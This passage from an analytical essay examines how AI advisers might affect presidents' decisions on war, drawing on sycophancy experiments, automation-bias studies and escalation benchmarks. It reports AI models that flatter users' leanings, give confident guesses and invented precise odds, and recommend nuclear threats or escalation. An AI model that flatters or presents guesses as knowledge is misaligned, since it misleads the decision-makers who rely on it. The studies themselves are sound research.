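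The most extensive evidence on the first point is fairly reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one the researchers had instructed to be more flattering.

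The ordinary AI flattered people, giving 63 per cent more arguments for their first leaning than against it. Yet the chats moved people away from that leaning, and brought the choices of those who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. More flattery weakened the effect, but even the most flattering AI did not push people significantly further apart than they were without any chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82 per cent thought that AI would drive people apart.

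Their explanation is that even a flattering answer contained enough facts and objections to outweigh the flattery. The AI gave roughly five arguments for a person's leaning for every three against it, a smaller bias than the six to two among the like-minded advisers in the earlier example of group polarization. A novice president with a loyal inner circle might hear more objections from a flattering AI than from his own team.

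But these participants had only just formed their opinions and had no public commitments to defend. A president may have wanted a war for years or promised it to an ally, and he can use the AI to collect arguments for what he has already decided. The chats also made people more confident that they had chosen well, even on tasks with no correct answer.

A chatbot can also flatter users through what it emphasizes. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 American ChatGPT users each asked the same questions twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off, just before the midterm elections. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT openly recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the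 slant seems to have come from what the answers stressed. The results are preliminary and the shift was tiny. But a novice would find it hard to notice a change of emphasis, and a president's staff could avoid this particular problem by turning the memory off.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, even though they also rated it as more sycophantic. But the three groups made similar donations.

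That supports half of Yarhi-Milo's warning, because the AI had authority but little effect. People may decide on a donation mainly by their own values, which they know better than any adviser does. A president can't rely on his values in the same way to estimate whether a foreign army will surrender, so an AI's apparent authority might influence him more.

### Guesses that sound certain

Human advisers have a reason to sound precise to a leader who dislikes unknown odds. An AI can also produce precise figures for almost anything on request. In the memo on Iran, Claude put the chance of a rapid political collapse at 10 to 15 per cent, of a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 per cent, and of a stalemate with hardliners in charge at 35 to 45 per cent. Nobody knew enough about an unprecedented war to justify ranges only five or ten points wide. An inexperienced president might still find them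 more convincing than an analyst who admitted he didn't know.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are often plausible but false statements. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) described how a language model could cite a nonexistent article and attribute it to a real author. Anybody can check whether an article exists, but it takes much more knowledge to see that an AI has guessed how many of a dictator's police will report for work after he falls.

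Suppose a president asks an AI 100 questions about a country he may invade. The AI knows the answers to 70. It guesses at 15 of the others, gets 3 right, and says it doesn't know the remaining 15. The president then has 85 confident answers, of which 12 are wrong, and he can't tell which. An expert might recognise several of the wrong ones at once. If the AI had never guessed, the president would have had 70 correct answers and a list of 30 questions for his intelligence agencies.

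An inexperienced leader might still prefer the AI that guesses, because it answers more of his questions and he can't see its mistakes. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want a more flattering AI, which they found less useful and less enjoyable. But they tested flattery, and a novice could dislike obvious praise and still want a definite answer. His staff could reduce this risk by asking the AI what it doesn't know and by giving him its uncertain answers along with the rest.

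### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

People show automation bias when they rely too much on an automated system, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues illustrate aversion with the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

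In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn studied how people's background in AI affects their trust in it, using a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much because they overrated their own understanding, and people with a lot to come closest to trusting it the right amount. The results broadly fitted this pattern, although people with the least background distrusted AI only slightly.

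Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the recommendation would be right.

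| | West Point cadets | Comparable members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% |

When the AI was wrong, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets were no better than the public at accepting the AI's help when it was right. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the AI as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often the public changed their answers.

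Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but they can't prove it. The surveys took place three years apart, during which chatbots became common, and one sample was American while the other came from nine countries. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

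The table covers only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft again. In the harder rounds, the researchers completely hid one of the identifying features, so nobody could have known whether the advice was right. A president asking whether a regime will collapse cannot check the advice either, but he has more than ten seconds and people to consult, which should help him.

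A leader can also know about AI without knowing about foreign policy, or the reverse. If Horowitz and Kahn's pattern applies to presidents, one who has used a chatbot for a few months to draft speeches may trust its advice about a war more than one who has never tried it. Teaching him where such systems fail would probably take much less time than teaching him how occupations fail. It could make him more cautious about the AI's answers, but he still wouldn't know which answers about Iraq or Iran were wrong.

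An inexperienced president could have experts on his staff judge an AI's advice, but experts can follow an AI too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, a coin flip the specialists didn't know about determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The specialists went along with the agent on 86 per cent of the analytical choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

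Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial included no novices for comparison. But when the specialists explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A president who asked such people for an independent check on his AI adviser might hear the AI's opinion repeated by experts who believed it was mostly their own.

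## What changes when AI replaces advisers whom an experienced leader supervises

An experienced leader already has much of what a novice hopes to get from an AI adviser. He can think of awkward questions himself, and his staff prepare for them. If AI takes over the staff's work, he may lose more than he gains. However, the wartime uses of AI that journalists and officials have documented mostly involve choosing targets, not advising leaders on whether to fight.

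### What AI did in the war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps officers find targets and choose how to strike them. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to hit a target and proposes ways to do so, including which munitions to use. From late 2024 it also included Claude, which helped commanders list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

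The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI can therefore already do much of the work of a large human staff, at least in targeting.

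Some of the uses were broader. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that American commanders used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The report concerns the period of the strikes, when Trump had already decided to attack, though an assessment or a simulated battle could also influence a president who is still deciding.

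Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems mainly generate as many potential targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July the American commander had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Trump had reportedly confused tactical advice with strategic advice before the war, and a fast supply of targets may make that mistake easier to make.

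On the first day, a cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Klare, American intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions nobody challenges. He warned that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. Planners in 2003 also left their assumptions about occupying Iraq unchallenged, and faster planning would not have helped.

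### Proposals for a president's own AI

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes the clearest proposal for AI advice at the top of government in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*. He expects presidents to use AI because company executives and the president's own subordinates already do. In his design, the president talks to a central program that draws on several AI agents, each with access to classified and unclassified data. The agents could mirror the cabinet, with one each for State, Defense and the Treasury, or they could be divided by function, such as preparing briefings, analysing the law and looking for weaknesses in plans. He imagines Kennedy consulting such a system during the Cuban missile crisis after hearing from his human advisers.

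DiNapoli assumes that the AI would add to human advice, but he asks what would happen if a president began to defer to it, or in effect replaced cabinet members with AI agents. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and American courts and government lawyers have long held that some presidential decisions can't be delegated. It is unclear how this would apply to a president who formally makes every decision but always follows the AI. DiNapoli also warns that a flattering AI could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

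He was responding to Alan Rozenshtein, who had imagined a different system, trained on the president's own views, that any official could consult to check whether their work matched those views. Such a system could weaken implicit monitoring even if every human adviser stayed. People tend to agree with an audience whose views they know, as they did in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues. An adviser who can look up what the president thinks about an invasion has less reason to prepare for an open-minded question about it.

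Little is known about AI advice on whether to go to war. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and April 2026, and found only 12 relevant papers. They point out that the most consequential uses are the least visible, since governments and AI companies both have reasons not to disclose them. A president may already have asked an AI whether to start a war without the public hearing about it. The argument that an experienced leader would be worse off replacing his advisers with AI is therefore mostly inferred from what Saunders wrote about human advisers.

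### What an experienced leader may lose

Human advisers prepare carefully for a knowledgeable president, as Cheney and Powell did in October 1990, partly because their careers could suffer if he finds a mistake. An AI has no career to protect, and knowing that the president once ran the CIA doesn't make it check a plan again. How readily it expresses doubt or recommends force depends largely on its training, which other people finished before the president began using it.

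In the earlier example, an adviser who wanted a war exaggerated its chances of success unless the president would catch him at least a quarter of the time. An AI that replaced him might instead overstate those chances in 20 per cent of cases, whoever is asking.

| Leader | Share of exaggerations he would catch | Exaggerated advice he accepts from the human adviser | Exaggerated advice he accepts from the AI |
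|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 40% | None, because the adviser tells the truth | 12% of cases |
| Inexperienced | 10% | 90% of cases | 18% of cases |

The inexperienced leader does far better with the AI. The experienced leader does worse, because he now has to catch errors that his reputation used to prevent. His knowledge helps him only when he monitors the AI directly, and he misses more than half of the errors. This result depends on how much of an experienced leader's advantage comes from implicit monitoring. The evidence for that is a set of psychology experiments and a few episodes like the one in 1990.

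A president may also find it hard to dismiss an AI. Hours before the strikes on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but according to Olson the Pentagon had built it so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months. By May the government had barred Anthropic from military work for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had brought in OpenAI and others. The dispute was about what Anthropic would let the government do, not about bad advice. Fear of losing a contract does give a company a reason to improve its model's advice, but changing a model takes time, whereas a general who expects hard questions can revise his briefing overnight.

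Using an AI adviser also means relying on people the president may never meet. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects policy briefs from an Australian project on how AI could affect decisions to go to war. In one, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Mitja Sienknecht describe "integrators", who fit a developer's product into an organisation and whose role people often overlook. Integrators can influence which documents the AI receives and which instructions it follows, so in Saunders's terms they become the president's agents. A president who was once an ambassador knows how to question a defence secretary but may not know what to ask an engineer. In another brief, Sarah Logan writes that intelligence agencies can't easily examine the data they get from commercial suppliers.

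Human advisers can also resign, and a president who wants to avoid that has to take their objections seriously. They share some of the blame for a bad decision too, though perhaps not much more than an AI would. In the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to behave selfishly or generously. They held human advisers slightly more responsible than AI advisers for selfish behaviour (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7), but didn't punish decision-makers any less for following a human than for following an AI. A president's critics may react differently when the decision is a war and the adviser is a famous general.

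Some of the incentives that make human advisers careful also make them unreliable. The Lowy Institute's *When confidence becomes policy* notes that advisers have reputations to consider, which can distort what they emphasise or suppress. Rumsfeld's desire for a leaner army influenced what his staff studied before the invasion of Iraq. An AI has no department to protect and no earlier advice to defend. An experienced leader who replaces an ambitious adviser with an AI therefore removes both a bias and an incentive to be careful, and it is hard to say in general which matters more.

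The sociologist Jenny Davis is one of several scholars who defend keeping human experts. In Erskine's report, she argues for "experts-in-the-loop", meaning that senior officers and intelligence specialists should remain at the centre of decisions on force. She thinks a fully automated system would be inadequate, as would one run by technicians, because interpreting an AI's output takes knowledge of the subject. Saunders similarly holds that a president can't supervise advice he doesn't understand, but Davis applies the point to the staff. Page, by contrast, argues that AI lets laypeople check experts, though he was writing about the public's dependence on experts in general. Neither Davis nor Page directly addresses whether a president should replace a team he already supervises well.

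In a joint brief, Erskine and Davis also expect reliance on AI to make governments worse at learning from their mistakes. They argue that it would hide some of the steps in a decision, turn deference to the computer into standard procedure, and tie plans to patterns in past data. After the failures of 2003, investigators and journalists could ask officials why nobody had prepared for the occupation. If an AI had written the plan, its developers might not be able to explain why it left something out.

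Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, doubts that it can do advisers' job at all. He argues in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that strategy requires a broad understanding of the world and an ability to see beyond past data, which he thinks generative AI lacks. Claude's memo for Alex de Waal, which predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, is some evidence against him. But American officials had predicted this too, so the memo doesn't show that an AI could have replaced them.

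Other contributors to Erskine's report expect AI to help leaders who keep their human advisers. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that an opponent may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. They think trust between leaders still depends on personal contact, which an AI can't replace. An experienced president who had met his opponent several times could compare the AI's interpretation with his own impression.

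### Whether skill at supervising people carries over to AI

Direct monitoring would be more important with an AI adviser, so it matters whether people who question humans well also question AI well. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested this with 249 people. Each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The teams worked on puzzles, such as why a machine had broken down. Every member had clues that nobody else had, and the followers could talk only to the leader. The leader then estimated the probability of each of five possible answers.

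People who got good results from human teams usually also got good results from AI teams. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. The corrected figure was still 0.69 when they also controlled for the leaders' own puzzle-solving ability, general intelligence and typing speed. With both kinds of team, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth conversation. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, compared with 10 per cent for those one standard deviation below.

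This suggests that an experienced leader's habit of asking questions would still be useful with an AI. But Weidmann and colleagues designed the puzzles so that nobody needed outside knowledge, so they measured something closer to general executive skill, which Saunders doesn't count as foreign-policy experience. A former governor who is good at drawing people out might do just as well with an AI as a former diplomat. The followers also had no reason to hide anything, and each team collectively had all the clues it needed, whereas a president planning an occupation has to notice when information is missing from his whole team.

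Some leaders said that strong human followers were better to work with than AI ones because the humans filtered information and occasionally suggested a better way to approach the puzzle. The elder Bush would probably have missed this kind of help if he had replaced Scowcroft with an AI system. Newer AI systems may be better at providing it than GPT-4o was.

Christopher Whyte ran two large simulations to study how military and policy professionals react when AI has different roles in a crisis, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where he teaches. Some participants had no AI, some had it as a decision aid, and some faced a crisis in which it had the authority to make decisions. Participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. Those who had it only as an aid behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI.

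Asking for more intelligence is a kind of direct monitoring, so Whyte's participants may have partly made up for their unfamiliarity with the AI by checking more. They might check less as they got used to it. Whyte doubts that exposure alone would settle their behaviour, because they were also unsure who was in command and who was morally responsible. But the AI in his simulations took over the leader's authority, whereas an AI that replaced advisers would leave the leader in charge. Whyte's results suggest that a president who treated such an AI as another aid would behave much as he does now.

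In a related study, Whyte asked almost 700 emergency-management and security professionals from four countries to respond to a foreign government's interference in an election. The attackers were human hackers, hackers who used AI, or an AI that ran the whole operation. According to the VCU Wilder School, experience and education affected how participants responded to hackers who used AI, but made no difference when the AI ran the attack. Most participants became more cautious in that case, while a small group who believed AI could replace their whole profession acted recklessly. The AI belonged to the attacker, so this is only weak evidence about AI advisers, but it suggests that experience may help less when AI makes a situation unfamiliar.

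Experienced leaders may not want to replace their advisers. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reports that experienced professionals in civilian fields often put their own expertise ahead of an AI's recommendations. One called the recommendations "just another piece of information". A president who felt the same way would keep his human team, but he might not notice if his departments cut their staff and let AI draft the papers that reach him.

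### Testing and comparing AI advisers

Before a president relies on an AI, his staff can ask it the same question a hundred times, changing one detail each time, which he can't do with his defence secretary. They can also be as suspicious as they like without offending it, whereas human agents in the experiments on distrust often responded to controls by making less effort. Thorough testing could make up for some of the implicit monitoring that an experienced leader loses.

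Chupilkin (2025) ran such a test in *The Prompt War*. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that it was the leader of a major power and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, whether to order an invasion. One of his five scenarios closely resembles Iraq in 2003. The target country is under sanctions and may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, and the plan is to seize its capital within weeks and install an interim authority. Chupilkin varied seven facts, such as the expected casualties and the chance of victory, to produce 128 versions of each scenario, and he asked about each version 100 times.

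The average rating for the scenario resembling Iraq was 33, and 18 per cent of the ratings were above 50. Across all five scenarios, strong domestic support raised the rating by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. International condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by much less, and civilian deaths lowered it least. A president who knew this could discount the model's advice on a popular war. But Chupilkin asked only for a number, so his test doesn't show whether the model would have identified the lack of a plan to police the capital.

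He also found large differences between models. The average rating was 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so switching models could change the advice greatly. Most of the models still gave the most weight to domestic support and the chance of victory.

More recent models differ too. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, tested eight models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate a crisis. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in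 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended a nuclear strike most often, in 1.9 per cent.

The models also often gave inconsistent answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A president who asks an AI once may get a recommendation that it wouldn't repeat. If his staff ask several times, they can at least see how stable the answer is. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or strikes most often when the state they were advising was North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

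Earlier tests had raised similar concerns. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all escalated simulated conflicts, and a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. In an earlier 400-scenario benchmark, described in CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China.

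Developers have since released newer models, so the results show how much models can differ rather than what a president would hear from one today. The tests also have no correct answers. Jensen and colleagues deliberately provided none, and they note that recommending different actions to different states may be sensible strategy. A president can learn from a test that one model recommends force more often than another, but he needs to know the subject to judge which one gives better advice.

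Comparing several models is easier, because even a novice can tell from their disagreement that something is uncertain. If three models each give bad advice 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Models trained on much the same material probably share some errors. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers and related models could make failures coincide across ministries and even between allies.

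An AI might also give better answers to a leader who knows the subject, as Egorov and Sonin's theory of flattery predicts. Something like implicit monitoring would then survive, although the AI would be responding to the leader's beliefs rather than to fear of him. But if the AI responds only to signs of expertise, a novice might get the same benefit by writing that an expert will check the answer. Developers could also have experts judge a model's answers during training. Every leader would then benefit from the experts' knowledge, and the experienced leader would lose some of his advantage even if the advice he received didn't get worse.

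### When human advisers all use the same AI

In the near future, presidents are more likely to keep human advisers who use AI to prepare than to replace them with AI. This could make the team worse even if it improves each adviser. Suppose the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to notice that nobody has planned to police an enemy capital. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose they all consult the same AI, which cuts each one's chance of missing the problem to 10 per cent but makes them all miss it in the same cases. The chance that nobody tells the president rises from 0.8 to 10 per cent.

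The leader may not realise that this has happened, because three departments that agree seem to confirm one another. In a study by Herdagdelen and colleagues, specialists mostly repeated an AI agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. DiNapoli's separate agents for State, Defense and the Treasury could have the same problem. DiNapoli would keep their data apart so that one agent's invented facts wouldn't spread to the others. But if they all ran on the same model, they could still share its tendencies and overlook the same things.

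Better AI could even make advisers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Some of these are errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no warning. The West Point experiment couldn't test for such errors, although they are the most relevant to a case like Iraq, where the plan's main fault was something it left out.

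Implicit monitoring could help here, because human advisers who expect questions from a well-informed president have a reason to check the AI's work before presenting it. A novice's advisers could pass it on unchecked. If this inference from Saunders is right, an experienced president would keep much of his advantage as long as his advisers knew enough to check the AI. Erskine and Davis warn that governments may reduce the time they allow for checking until checking seems unnecessary.

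A president could also ask one department to prepare its advice without AI, or ask advisers to write down their own views before they consult AI. Yee-Kuang Heng suggests in Erskine's report that Australia's defence analysts should have a "challenge function", with people whose job is to question analysis produced with AI.

### A comparison in numbers

Whether AI advice would improve war decisions overall depends partly on how many leaders are experienced. The figures below are invented and show the share of bad war plans that each kind of leader would approve.

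| Leader | With a human team | With AI alone | With an AI whose errors only a knowledgeable leader catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Inexperienced | 40% | 20% | 35% |

If *p* is the share of leaders who are experienced, leaders with human teams approve 10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) per cent of bad plans. If they all relied on AI alone, they would approve 20 per cent. The AI therefore helps overall if

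20 < 10*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* < 2/3.

When half of leaders are experienced, switching to AI cuts the overall rate from 25 to 20 per cent. When three quarters are experienced, the switch raises the rate from 17.5 to 20 per cent. Experienced leaders do worse with AI in both cases.

The threshold depends heavily on how good the AI is, and the case against replacing a well-supervised team weakens as AI improves. If leaders who used AI approved only 15 per cent of bad plans, it would help overall unless more than five sixths of leaders were experienced. If that rate fell below 10 per cent, even experienced leaders would do better to replace their teams with AI.

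If half of leaders are experienced and only the inexperienced ones switch to AI, the overall share of bad plans approved falls to 15 per cent, lower than if everyone switched or nobody did. But this requires inexperienced leaders to recognise their inexperience, as George W. Bush did in foreign policy. An overconfident novice might keep his human advisers and go on approving 40 per cent of bad plans.

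Both kinds of leader do better with the AI in the last column than with a human team, so the AI helps overall whatever the share of experienced leaders. But the gap between them only narrows from 30 percentage points to 27. The inexperienced leader now approves more than four times as many bad plans as the experienced one, up from exactly four times.

The kind of mistakes the AI makes determines which of the two AI columns is more realistic. A novice's staff could catch an invented source, but it takes someone who knows about military occupations to notice that a fluent and accurate plan for one leaves out who will pay the police.
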